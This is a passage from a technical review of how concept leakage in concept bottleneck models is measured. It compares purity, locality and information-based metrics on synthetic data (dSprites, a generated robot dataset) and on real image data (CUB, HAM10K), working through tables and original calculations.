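- If every test image had a black background, the scores could not carry information about the background, because it would never vary.

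The last case is a problem for the 2023 experiment, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computed OIS and NIS on the clean test images. The higher scores must therefore have another immediate cause. The units may have learned to signal the class and continued to do so on black backgrounds by using the object instead. That would still be leakage between concepts caused by the false cue, but the leaked information would not come from the background.

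Alternatively, the units may have ranked images less well by their own concepts, but rounding hid the difference. Both scores count that as impurity too, as in case D. The signs of the differences between the purity and oracle matrices would show which explanation is right.

A more direct test would give each test image a random background and train a probe to predict that background from each concept score. The background would then be independent of the concepts and the label, so an AUC reliably above 0.5 would mean that the score carries information about the background. CTL compares each score with the task label, so it could detect the original cue without a probe, but only on test images with class backgrounds. The conditional measure would be 0 on any of these images because the concept set is complete.

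### Measuring which part of the image a score depends on

*Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names sensitivity to irrelevant features, such as background variations, as one of two inherent causes of unreliable concepts. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) provide a group of tests for this problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in June 2025. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features, such as pixels, that is enough to predict the concept. A model respects locality if each concept's score depends only on that concept's local region.

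The synthetic images have one, two, four or eight locations, each holding a triangle or a square. Every location has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle", so an image with two locations has four concepts. The shapes at different locations are independent, so the shape at one location does not help a model predict the shape at another. The training sets contain 256 images for one or two locations and 1,024 for four or eight.

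Raman and colleagues define three metrics:

- **Locality leakage** measures how far a concept score can move when an optimiser changes everything outside the concept's region. For an image x, it is (1/k) Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, where x′ can be any image that matches x inside the region of concept j.
- **Locality intervention** uses only images from the dataset. For each concept, it finds another image with the same concept label whose score differs the most, and averages those differences over the concepts.
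- **Locality masking** covers part of the image with a constant colour. Covering a concept's own region should change its score a lot, and covering the region of an unrelated concept should not change it.

Locality leakage measures how much a score can change, including on images that would never occur. Despite its name, it doesn't measure leakage as defined here.

Raman and colleagues trained convolutional concept predictors with 3 to 7 layers, all of which reached perfect concept and task accuracy. Locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every model and above 0.9 for every 7-layer model. Depth still affected leakage when they held constant either the number of parameters or the receptive field (the area of the image that can affect a unit). But greater depth did not raise leakage in small fully connected networks.

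Changes to training helped little. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered locality leakage to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy. Locality leakage stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 with adversarial training, which includes such altered images in the training data.

Locality intervention gave much lower values. A model trained on half the available concept combinations scored 0.06 on the eight-object images, and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The two images must share a concept label but may look different inside the region, so on photographs some of the difference may come from the region itself, for example because one red wing is in shadow.

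### The locality metrics disagree with one another

Raman and colleagues also compared an ordinary CBM with concept embedding models (CEMs) and ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors:

| Data | Model | Locality leakage | Change after masking own region | Change after masking an unrelated region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | CBM, 7 layers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
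| Synthetic | CEM | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Synthetic | ProbCBM | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| CUB | CBM, 7 layers | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM, 7 layers | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the synthetic images, the ordinary CBM is the worst model by locality leakage and the best by masking. A perfectly local model would also score 0.50 when its own region is covered. Its scores are near 0 for half the images and near 1 for the other half, so whatever fixed score it gives an empty location, the average change is 0.5. The CBM is therefore close to ideal when a plain patch covers part of the image, yet an optimised pattern can push its scores all the way from one end to the other. (The caption says that Raman and colleagues did not evaluate masking on the synthetic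 data, although the table contains these values, so the comparison needs checking.)

Neural networks are generally vulnerable to patterns optimised to fool them, so a high locality leakage may reflect that weakness more than the image regions a model normally uses. To limit this effect, Raman and colleagues penalised large changes to the image, and they still found slightly altered images with a locality leakage near 1. But adversarial patterns are often subtle, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs partly because of their lower locality leakage, but the masking results on the synthetic data suggest the opposite.

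On CUB, covering the relevant body part changed the scores barely more than covering an unrelated one. A model could still predict the colour of a bird's tail with the tail hidden, presumably because tail colour is correlated with the colour of the body or head.

Raman and colleagues also give a theorem about predicting one concept from others. They state that if the known concepts include s clues, each occurring in at least a fraction β of images and giving the right value with probability at least 1 − α, then some predictor has an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. The proof multiplies the probabilities that each clue is absent, which is valid only if the clues are independent. For example, if ten clues are identical copies of one that occurs in 30% of images, the chance that an image has no clue is 70%, but the formula gives 3%. A bird's tail and body colours are unlikely to be independent,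 so the bound may be far too optimistic for birds.

### Why OIS and NIS don't track locality

Raman and colleagues computed OIS and NIS for models of every depth on the two-object images. OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and NIS between 0.41 and 0.47, although locality leakage differed widely between the 3-layer and 7-layer models. They conclude that OIS and NIS fail to distinguish models with low locality leakage from those with high leakage. They describe OIS and NIS as complementary to the locality leakage metrics, because OIS and NIS compare predictions with true concepts and do not measure which parts of the image produced those predictions.

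That reading is right. Leakage concerns the information in a model's output, and locality concerns the part of the input that the model used to compute it. Either problem can occur without the other:

| Unit | Leaks? | Respects locality? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts tail colour perfectly, but from the chest | No | No |
| Looks only at the fur, but gives cats 0.99 and dogs 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Scores a square on the left 0.99 or 0.97, depending on the shape on the right | Yes | No |

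The last unit also shows why the two kinds of metric can differ in size. Changing the shape on the right moves the unit's score by only 0.02, so locality intervention would be close to zero. If the unit does the same for triangles, with scores of 0.01 and 0.03, its score reveals the other shape completely. That is a leak of one full bit, so OIS with a good probe would be high. Conversely, if a score is exactly right on every real image but jumps from 0 to 1 when an optimiser alters the background, locality leakage would be 1 and OIS would be 0.

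Adding a direct connection from the input to the label also failed to improve locality in Raman and colleagues' experiments. Such a connection can reduce leakage because the concept scores no longer have to contain all the information needed for the task, but locality leakage remained near 1 for models with 5 and 7 layers.

The comparison shows that OIS and NIS are insensitive to poor locality, but it provides little evidence of how well they measure leakage, because the models' true leakage was unknown. The OIS values are close to what sampling noise alone produced on the hand-built pure scores. The NIS values, which range from 0.41 to 0.47, are harder to explain. A leak-free model should score about 0.5 or slightly more, so these below-chance values suggest estimation error or a side effect of how the metric removes the niche.

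### Tests with a graded alteration

Neither experiment on false cues or locality varied the strength of an alteration and recorded how a leakage metric responded. A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that did so with noise, blur or colour. Some recent work comes close:

- *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* plots how models respond to interventions under six corruption settings, but those plots show task accuracy and not leakage.
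- *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) corrupts images at five levels of severity and measures how much a model's answers vary across them. Its formula uses "Gini impurity", which is unrelated to the impurity in OIS. A model that gives the same wrong answer at every level scores 0.
- *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asks people to flag misleading concepts, such as those that describe the scenery behind a bird. When the background is itself a named concept, its influence is visible to the user, so this is a different problem from a bird concept that secretly encodes the background.

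Colour would probably be a better choice than blur or noise for a graded test. Blur makes the concepts harder to see, which can raise OIS even if nothing more leaks. A grey background leaves the object visible. Changing the share of images with a class background also changes the strength of the cue by a known amount. These are original calculations for the dSprites task:

| Images given a class background | Best task accuracy from the background alone | Information about the label in the background (bits) |
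|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 0 |
| 25% | 39% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 56% | 1.28 |
| 75% | 78% | 1.97 |
| 100% | 100% | 2.86 |

The last column gives the upper limit on how much the background can leak about the label when the test images follow the same rule. A model may use much less than this limit, especially when the true concepts already determine the label.

A model may also ignore the cue. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) planned a test on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. The three image models in the study did not seem to pick up this correlation, which made the results too noisy to use. The paper suggests trying synthetic cues such as coloured digits instead. A graded test would therefore need to check that the model uses the background, for example by shuffling the backgrounds between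 test images and measuring how far task accuracy falls.

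## A generated robot dataset with a deliberately missing concept

Extra information in a concept score does little harm if the head ignores it, so an evaluator needs to know both what the scores contain and what the model uses. The robot dataset that Skirzyński and colleagues built for a NeurIPS 2026 paper is suited to testing both, because the program that draws the robots also records which information the concepts lack. Four kinds of model trained on it show that what the scores contain can differ widely from what the model uses. One had almost no measurable leakage because it predicted the label without using its concepts, while another kept the missing information almost perfectly but mostly didn't use it.

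### The robots and their rule

Each image is a two-tone drawing, 32 by 32 pixels, of one of two invented robot types, Glorps and Drents. Seven features have two possible values each: head shape, body shape, ear shape, an open or closed mouth, and the presence of knees, elbows and antennae. Hands have six possible shapes and feet have ten, five pointy and five flat. This gives 2⁷ × 6 × 10 = 7,680 different robots, and the program draws each one in four colourings that don't depend on its type.

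The type depends on a score, which starts at −16.5:

- A closed mouth, a round head, a round body, antennae and triangular ears add 6 each.
- Pointy feet add 8.
- Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2.

The probability of a Glorp is σ(4.2 × score), where σ is the sigmoid. For example, a robot with a closed mouth, a round head, a round body, elbows and flat feet scores 18 − 2 − 16.5 = −0.5, so it is a Drent with probability 89%. With pointy feet it would score 7.5 and almost certainly be a Glorp. Only 8% of robots score 0.5 or −0.5. For the rest, the more likely type has a probability above 99%. A model given every feature would be 99% accurate.

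### What the concepts leave out

The training sample contains 3,800 robots with only six of the ten foot shapes. Pointy four-sided and flat five-sided feet make up 30% each, and pointy square, pointy rounded, flat square and flat trapezoid feet make up 10% each. The 10,000 test robots have all ten shapes in equal numbers.

Skirzyński and colleagues compare two hand-made concept sets, neither of which includes elbows. The "oracle" set has seven concepts, including "pointy feet". The "discovered" set replaces that concept with six, one for each foot shape in the training sample. This imitates researchers who name the details they have seen but miss the distinction that matters. A test robot with pointy three-sided feet and one with flat L-shaped feet both have a 0 for all six.

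*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) explains why such gaps are useful. It studies models with a residual, a group of extra units that have no assigned concept. If the concepts are already complete, the residual either adds nothing or leaks, so it is hard to tell whether a method that reduces leakage also makes the residual less expressive. Real datasets can also be made incomplete, as in CUB-Incomplete, for which Espinosa Zarlenga keeps a random 7 of the 28 groups of bird concepts. But a photograph contains much else that identifies a species, so knowing which labels were removed doesn't tell the experimenter what a model might leak in their place.

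For the robots, the rule gives the limits. These are original calculations, which assume that the other features are evenly mixed:

| Concept set and test robots | Best accuracy from true concepts | Most that can leak about the type (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, all robots | 93% | 0.11 |
| Discovered, foot shapes seen in training | 93% | 0.11 |
| Discovered, new foot shapes | 77% | 0.51 |
| Discovered, all robots | 87% | 0.27 |

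The two gaps affect training differently. Elbows are missing throughout, so joint training rewards a model for leaking them, as with the missing claws in the animal classifier. Foot shape is missing only at test time. Every training robot has exactly one of the six foot concepts, which reveals whether its feet are pointy, so training doesn't reward encoding anything about the other four shapes. Any leak about new feet must come from how the network generalises. The head has also never received an input with all six foot concepts absent, so it may do badly on new feet whether or not anything leaks.

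### The four architectures

- The **CBM** detects binary concepts and passes them to a logistic regression fitted to the true concept labels.
- The **CEM** passes a vector of 16 numbers for each concept, mixed from a "present" and an "absent" vector.
- **ProbCBM** represents each concept as a normal distribution over vectors, so it can express uncertainty.
- **ECBM** looks for the combination of concepts and label that best fits the image.

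*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECBM. The model has three networks, which score how well the image fits the label, the image fits the concepts, and the concepts fit the label. Each score is an "energy", which is lower for a better fit. To make a prediction, ECBM searches for the concepts and label with the lowest weighted sum of the three energies.

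The weights determine whether the concepts affect the model's answer. Skirzyński and colleagues list weights of 1, 1 and 0.01 for prediction, in the order just given. Suppose the image favours Glorp by 1 unit of energy and the concepts favour Drent by 10. The weighted preferences are 1 and 0.1, so the model answers Glorp. During an intervention the weights are 0, 0 and 3, so only the concepts count and the answer becomes Drent.

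### A near-zero score for a model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for one training run of each architecture on the discovered concepts. From the highest scores to the lowest:

| Architecture | Mean CTL | Mean ICL |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ProbCBM has the highest leakage on both measures. Its average of 0.1084 over 12 concepts gives a total of 1.3, and a single unit can contribute at most 1, so at least two units must contribute. The CBM's values are a useful reference point because its concept detectors were not trained on the robot's type. Each model was run only once, so the small gap in CTL between ProbCBM and the CEM may not be repeatable.

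The table also can't show that the missing foot concept caused any of this leakage. Showing that would require the same scores for models trained on the oracle set, or separate scores for test robots with familiar feet and those with new feet. The generator makes it easy to separate these two groups.

ECBM's near-zero scores are misleading because the model bypasses its concepts before an intervention. Skirzyński and colleagues tested the concepts' contribution by retraining ECBM with the weights of both concept terms set to zero, so it learned only to predict the type. Accuracy rose in all four runs, from an average of 74.6% to 82.5%. On robots with new feet, it rose from 66.3% to 77.1%. ECBM uses the same image encoding to predict the concepts and the type, and learning the concepts apparently made that encoding worse for predicting the type.

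CTL and ICL can't detect this because their formulas don't include the model's prediction. If a hard CBM has perfect concepts and we replace its head with an unrelated network that goes straight from the image to the label, CTL, ICL, OIS and the conditional measure all stay at 0, but the concepts no longer explain anything about the prediction.

A bypass, such as a direct connection from input to label, can even lower the scores. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator has separately shown that the label depends on the concepts.

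ECBM's ICL of exactly 0.0000 may have another cause. With clipping, estimation noise should leave an average over 66 pairs slightly positive. Xu and colleagues round the concepts to 0 or 1 at the end of the search. If the scores were computed from rounded or nearly constant values, that would also make them low.

The problem also affects models that aren't energy-based. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a "linearity problem" that causes recent CBMs to bypass the concept bottleneck entirely.

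### Foot shape that the CEM encodes but hardly uses

The CEM has no such bypass, but it is unclear how much of the information in its concept vectors the head uses. Skirzyński and colleagues fitted two logistic regression probes to predict whether a robot's feet were pointy from the six vectors for the feet that the head receives, 96 numbers in total. They trained and tested the first probe on test robots with new foot shapes, using five-fold cross-validation. They trained the second on the training robots and tested it on the robots with new foot shapes.

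They also measured the head's response directly, as the average difference in its logit for "Glorp" between robots with pointy and flat feet.

| Training run | Probe fitted on new feet | Probe fitted on training robots | Logit gap, familiar feet | Logit gap, new feet | Task accuracy, new feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 89.9% | 11.3 | 7.7 | 83.1% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 57.6% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 74.1% |
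| 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 8.4 | 0.1 | 73.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 47.5% | 13.3 | 0.9 | 71.2% |

The first probe shows that the information is present in every run. The second shows that it is often not in the form that separates pointy from flat feet in the training robots, which is the only form the head could learn. In runs 2 to 4, the head barely responds to the shape of new feet.

Run 1's task accuracy on new feet is 83.1%, well above the 77% that the true concepts allow. The test sample has about 4,000 such robots, so the sampling error is only about 0.6 points, and the model must be using information that its concept labels lack. The other three runs stay below 77%, so their accuracy doesn't prove that they use such information.

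The probe's 29.6% in run 3 is below the 50% that guessing would give, since half of the new feet are pointy. The probe found a real pattern but applied the labels in reverse, possibly because two of the new shapes resemble training shapes of the opposite kind. The new pointy trapezoid has a flat counterpart in the training sample, and the new flat rounded foot has a pointy one. A network that encodes mainly the outline would confuse each new shape with its counterpart.

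A metric based on mutual information would give all four runs nearly the same score. If the vectors reveal whether new feet are pointy, the rule implies that they supply about 0.4 bits of information on the type of those robots beyond the concept labels. A perfect estimator of the conditional measure should therefore find at least that much in every run, although the gap in the head's response ranges from 7.7 to almost zero. The metric is still correct, since leakage is defined by what the learned concepts contain, but a developer couldn't use the score to identify which of these models depends on the leak.

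The first probe's near-perfect result is less remarkable than it looks, because the probe has 96 numbers with which to separate two foot shapes from two others, and many encodings that preserve the image would allow that. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the result is due to training.

### Giving a model its own answers back

An intervention supplies a concept's value and also changes how that value is encoded. Suppose a CEM gives knees a probability of 0.7 and the user confirms that the robot has knees. The answer about knees stays the same, but the head now receives the pure "present" vector instead of a 70:30 mixture of the "present" and "absent" vectors.

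To separate the two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated their interventions but supplied the model's own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. They intervened on the same concepts in the same robots, and rounding did not change any concept from present to absent or back, so any change in accuracy comes from the rounding.

They ran this on the two hand-made sets and three automatic ones: one with machine-made labels, one with concepts written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one called "CLIP words" after CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Each cell shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, first with the model's own answers and then with the true labels. Each value is the average of the results from correcting up to one, up to three and all concepts, and covers only the robots selected for intervention.

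| Concept set | CBM | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.0 / +25.4 | −16.4 / +18.0 | −15.3 / +3.2 | −11.2 / −1.6 |
| Discovered | 0.0 / +27.7 | −18.0 / +9.3 | −17.7 / −6.7 | −6.0 / +3.5 |
| Machine-labelled | −11.3 / −14.7 | −3.6 / −1.0 | −13.8 / −9.7 | −44.5 / −43.2 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 / −7.8 | −5.1 / −3.7 | −17.1 / −15.3 | −42.3 / −42.9 |
| CLIP words | −5.2 / −5.2 | −5.3 / −4.1 | −17.0 / −15.2 | −40.2 / −41.7 |

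On the automatic sets, a model loses about as much accuracy with its own answers as with the true ones. The harm therefore comes mostly from the replacement and hardly at all from the answers supplied. (The same paper also tests interventions on two real image datasets, Derm7pt and CUB.)

The CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM also lose accuracy on both hand-made sets when they get their own answers back, and the CEM loses far more there than on the automatic sets, so we can't conclude that bad concepts cause the drop. The automatic sets differ because correct answers don't make up for the loss. With the true labels, the CEM's accuracy is 34 points higher than with its own answers on the oracle set and 27 points higher on the discovered set, but at most 3 points higher on any automatic set.

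The CBM's zeros on the hand-made sets follow from its design, because its head already receives binary values, so nothing changes. Its losses on the automatic sets fit a "label-free" version of the model, which gets its concept labels from CLIP. In that version, an intervention moves the concept's score to the 5th or 95th percentile of the training scores, so the head's input changes even if the answer doesn't.

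The test reveals the bypass in ECBM that CTL and ICL did not detect. An intervention makes ECBM predict from its concepts instead of from the image. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points on the automatic sets when the model was given back the same concept values, which should have made little difference if the label had already depended on those concepts.

For the other models, the drop is harder to interpret. Rounding removes legitimate uncertainty as well as leaks, and the head may be less well fitted to the pure vectors. Uncertainty is especially important here because Skirzyński and colleagues intervene only on robots for which, by the model's own probabilities, the answers have more than a 20% chance of changing the prediction. Many of these robots have a concept the model is unsure about, and rounding 0.55 to "present" discards that uncertainty.

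This matters for S_int, the intervention score that Parisini and colleagues used as their reference for leakage. On the oracle set, the CEM loses 16 points from the replacement alone, but it gains more than that from the correct labels and ends 18 points ahead. A score that counts only the net loss would not show the 16-point drop.

With the discovered set, true labels change the scores of the CBM, CEM and ProbCBM by +27.7, +9.3 and −6.7 points respectively, and the models with higher CTL gain less. This agrees with the claim that CTL predicts how models respond to interventions, but the comparison is rough, and three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six. ECBM breaks the pattern because it has the lowest CTL but gains only 3.5 points.

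ProbCBM's poor response to corrections may have little to do with leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler rule based on the mouth, feet and knees. When a concept is corrected, ProbCBM replaces it with a "present" or "absent" vector, both learned to match its own detector. Two of the three concepts were so hard to recognise that the detector did no better than chance. For each of these, the "present" and "absent" vectors ended up almost identical, so a correction barely changed the head's input.

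### What the robot generator can and can't control

The robots come with a software package, *Concept Benchmark*, that lets users vary how fine-grained the concepts are, how good the annotations are, and the rule that determines the label. The earlier synthetic sets vary fewer properties of the task, but some of them offer more control over the leak:

| Data | Does a network learn the concepts? | What the experimenter can vary | What is known about the leak |
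|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built scores | No | Whether the scores leak | Exact amount |
| Gaussian generator | Not in the main test | Size of the leak, noise, numbers of examples, features and concepts | Direction of change |
| TabularToy | Yes | Correlation between concepts, which concepts to remove | Upper limit |
| dSprites and 3D Shapes | Yes | Number of dependencies between concepts, backgrounds, which concepts to remove | Upper limit |
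| Robots | Yes | Rule, label noise, foot shapes in training, detail of the concepts, missing concept labels, image resolution, images or text | Upper limit |

The factor of 4.2 in the rule sets the label noise, and a smaller factor would make more labels random. Missing annotations can also depend on the concept's value. In one setting, the program drops a concept's label with probability 1.5p if the concept is present and 0.5p if it is absent, which simulates an annotator who tends to overlook a feature.

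The generator doesn't plant a leak of known size, so the dataset can't be used to check whether a score of 0.1084 is correct. The settings listed for the experiments also don't include one for correlation between concepts, like δ in TabularToy. The robots' features vary independently, except for the foot concepts, which exclude one another. The dataset is therefore a weak test of the part of CTL, ICL and OIS that corrects for genuine correlations.

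The package's other task, checking whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, has no missing concept. Its 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block is correct, and together they determine the label, so the conditional measure would be 0 for every model.

The text version of the robots could provide a trained network that is known not to leak a particular concept, which the images can't. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a caption for each robot, and one collection of captions never mentions antennae. A network trained on those captions has no direct information about antennae, so a probe that predicted them from its concept scores would reveal an error in the metric. The evaluator would first have to check the captions, because GPT-4o-mini received the robot's attributes and its wording might still contain clues about the antennae.

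## How far results on synthetic data hold for real data

Three things might carry over from synthetic to real data: the size of a leakage score, the ranking of models or metrics, and the explanation of why a model failed. The size is the least likely to carry over, because annotation errors alone can produce a large score on real data. Some rankings have held, but not all. Explanations are the most likely to carry over, but researchers have rarely checked them on real data.

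### Leakage scores and interventions on photographs

Parisini and colleagues repeated their comparison of leakage scores with the intervention score S_int on two real datasets, CUB and HAM10K. CUB has 112 concepts and covers 200 bird species. HAM10K contains magnified images of skin lesions, with 18 concepts that describe a lesion's form, and the task is to separate benign lesions from malignant ones.

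| Data | Correlation of CTL with S_int | Correlation of ICL with S_int | Correlation of OIS with S_int |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Six synthetic settings (range) | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |

Of the three scores, CTL had the strongest correlation on both real datasets, as it had in five of the six synthetic settings. OIS had a correlation of at least 0.55 in every setting with synthetic images (dSprites and 3D Shapes), but practically zero on HAM10K, a dataset of real skin lesion images. One possible reason is that OIS also rises when a model predicts its concepts poorly. The concepts in the synthetic images are mostly easy to predict, but those of skin lesions probably aren't.

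These correlations are uncertain. If the p-values for CTL (0.009 on CUB and 0.018 on HAM10K) came from an ordinary significance test, they would correspond to about 12 and 23 models, and the 95% ranges for the correlations would be roughly 0.25 to 0.92 and 0.10 to 0.75. This is only an approximation because Parisini and colleagues pooled repeated measurements, but it suggests that the difference between the two datasets could be due to chance.

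To compute S_int, Parisini and colleagues train a separate head on the true concepts and subtract from its accuracy the accuracy of the model's own head when given the same true concepts. S_int does not use the model's accuracy before the intervention. If the 18 lesion concepts don't fully determine malignancy, a model could gain accuracy from leakage, lose all of that gain under intervention, and still have an S_int of 0, as long as it did as well on the true concepts as the separately trained head. S_int may therefore miss more leakage on HAM10K than on a dataset with complete concepts, which could also explain the lower correlations.

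### What annotation errors do to a score

When human annotators make mistakes, a leakage metric can count a model's correct answers as leakage, and the effect on the score can be large.

Suppose the task label y equals the true concept, which is present in half of the images, and annotators get a random 10% of the concept labels wrong. A perfect detector reports the true concept and nothing else. It shares 1 bit with y. The annotated concept shares only 0.53 bits with y, because a label that is wrong 10% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. By the formula,

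CTL = (1 − 0.53) / 1 = 0.47

although the detector leaks nothing. The same original calculation for other error rates, and for a task with 200 equally common classes where the concept is present in half of them, gives:

| Annotations that are wrong | CTL with a yes-or-no task label | CTL with 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.09 |

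The detector can reveal the true value even when it learns from randomly flipped labels, because its best output is still about 0.9 when the concept is present and 0.1 when it is absent.

Annotation errors can also reverse a ranking. A worse detector that makes its own random errors in 10% of cases shares 0.53 bits with y, the same as the annotations, so its CTL is 0 and it would rank as less leaky than the perfect detector.

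The other metrics have similar problems. The perfect detector scores 0.47 bits on the conditional leakage measure. If there is a second, independent concept with correct labels, the detector's OIS is 0.1. This is the same value as in case D, where the labels were right and the detector made the errors. ICL is unaffected if the concepts are independent. If two concepts always occur together and annotators make independent errors in 10% of each concept's labels, the annotated labels share 0.32 bits and the outputs of two perfect detectors share 1 bit, so ICL is 0.68.

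An evaluator can estimate this effect by having two people label the same sample of images. If each makes independent random errors 10% of the time, they will disagree on 18% of the labels, so the evaluator can work out the error rate from how often they disagree. The evaluator can then calculate what score a perfect detector would get and use it as a reference. This is harder when both annotators tend to overlook the same features, because they will agree on wrong labels.

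CTL scores are also hard to compare across datasets because they are divided by the entropy of the task label, which is why the right-hand column is so much lower. A CTL of 0.1 means about 0.75 bits on CUB but at most 0.1 bits on TabularToy.

### Swapping concept detectors between models

A different test needs no estimate of mutual information. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained several CBMs from different random starting points, then paired the concept detector of one with the head of another. If both detectors report the named concepts, each should also work with the other's head.

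In the animal classifier, one model might give cats 0.99 for fur and 0.97 for tail, while another gives them 0.97 for fur and 0.99 for tail. Each model reaches 100% accuracy with its own head. With the heads swapped, the models classify every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, and accuracy falls to 50%.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez ran the test on CUB and on generated pictures of coloured shapes. Each picture shows a circle, square or triangle in one of three colours and one of two sizes, on the left or the right, which gives ten concepts. The task has five classes that depend on shape and colour. They trained all the models jointly, and λ is again the weight of the concept loss.

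| Data | λ | Task accuracy with own head | Task accuracy with another model's head | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| Coloured shapes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

The real and synthetic results agree at λ = 1, where swapping does little or no harm. But Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not run CUB with a smaller λ, so their study does not show whether the collapse would also occur on photographs. The smaller λ is the more important case, since Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for their joint bird model. The two values of λ may not be directly comparable, because some implementations sum the concept losses and others average them.

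The CUB result also isn't quite zero. Each of the five detectors was more accurate with its own head than with any of the other four, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This would happen by chance about once in 3,000 experiments. The heads had therefore adapted slightly to their own detectors, either by using leaked information or by learning which mistakes their detector tends to make.

The collapse on the coloured shapes is weaker evidence about leakage than it looks, because the detectors at λ = 0.01 had learned little from their concept labels. They were right for 51.6% of the labels, while always answering "absent" would be right for 60% if the shapes, colours, sizes and positions are evenly mixed. An ordinary check of concept accuracy would have revealed this problem. Neither dataset shows whether the swap test can find a leak in a model that predicts its concepts well.

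The test can also miss a leak that every model shares. In the Blobs data, the leak came from the distance between each cluster and the concept boundary. Models trained on the same data may learn similar boundaries, so their soft scores would leak the same information in the same form, and a swap would do no damage.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried to prevent the problem by training each detector with five heads at once and hiding a random 20% of the concepts from each head. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after a swap from 26.1% to 48.6%. On CUB, it changed accuracy only from 70.2% to 70.5%, but swaps had hardly lowered accuracy there in the first place, so the benefit on real images is still unproven.

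### One set of labels for a whole species

One of the photographs in the swap study shows a groove-billed ani, a black bird with a heavy bill. Five detectors gave these probabilities for two of its concepts:

| Concept | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 | Detector 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| All-purpose bill | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

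The detectors' outputs conflict in almost exactly the same way for the legs and the bill, even though these are different parts of the bird. The head classified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Plausibly, some detectors identified the bird as an ani and others as a cowbird, and each output the concepts of the species it identified. This is only weak evidence because it comes from one photograph.

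The usual version of CUB encourages networks to infer concepts from the species, because its cleaned labels give every bird of a species the same concepts. A network that recognises the species can then predict all the concepts perfectly without using the legs, for example. If each unit's output matches its label exactly, CTL, ICL, OIS and the conditional measure are all 0, even if the network uses this shortcut. The synthetic tasks mostly prevent the shortcut. In TabularToy, for example, the class "at least two concepts present" contains four combinations of concepts, so knowing the class isn't enough to determine the concepts.

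Shared labels also make the conditional measure 0 for every model. Each species in the cleaned data has its own list of concepts, so the concepts determine the species and H(y | c) is 0. With the original annotations of individual photographs, the concepts don't determine the species, so the same network could score well above 0 on the same photographs.

### Correlated concepts and vector outputs

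Real concepts are often strongly correlated, which limits what ICL can measure. Parisini and colleagues use the version of ICL that gave 0 for the animal classifier, which divides each mutual information by the entropies of its two variables. If two labels always agree, the subtracted term is 1, its maximum, so ICL is 0 whatever the units contain.

For two concepts that are each present in half of the images, the highest possible ICL is 0.81 if the labels agree 75% of the time, 0.47 if they agree 90%, and 0.08 if they agree 99%. A low average ICL on CUB could therefore mean that little leaks, or that the highest possible score is low for many pairs of labels. An evaluator could divide each pair's score by its maximum, but the result would be very sensitive to estimation errors for pairs that nearly always agree.

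Vector outputs are a further obstacle. The correlations on CUB and HAM10K come from soft and logit CBMs, which represent each concept as a single number, so they are not evidence about concept embedding models (CEMs), which use a vector for each concept. The KSG estimator that Parisini and colleagues use can give estimates that are far too low for vectors. Small samples make this worse on real data, since the CUB test set has only 5,794 photographs, about 29 per species.

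### Whether an explanation transfers

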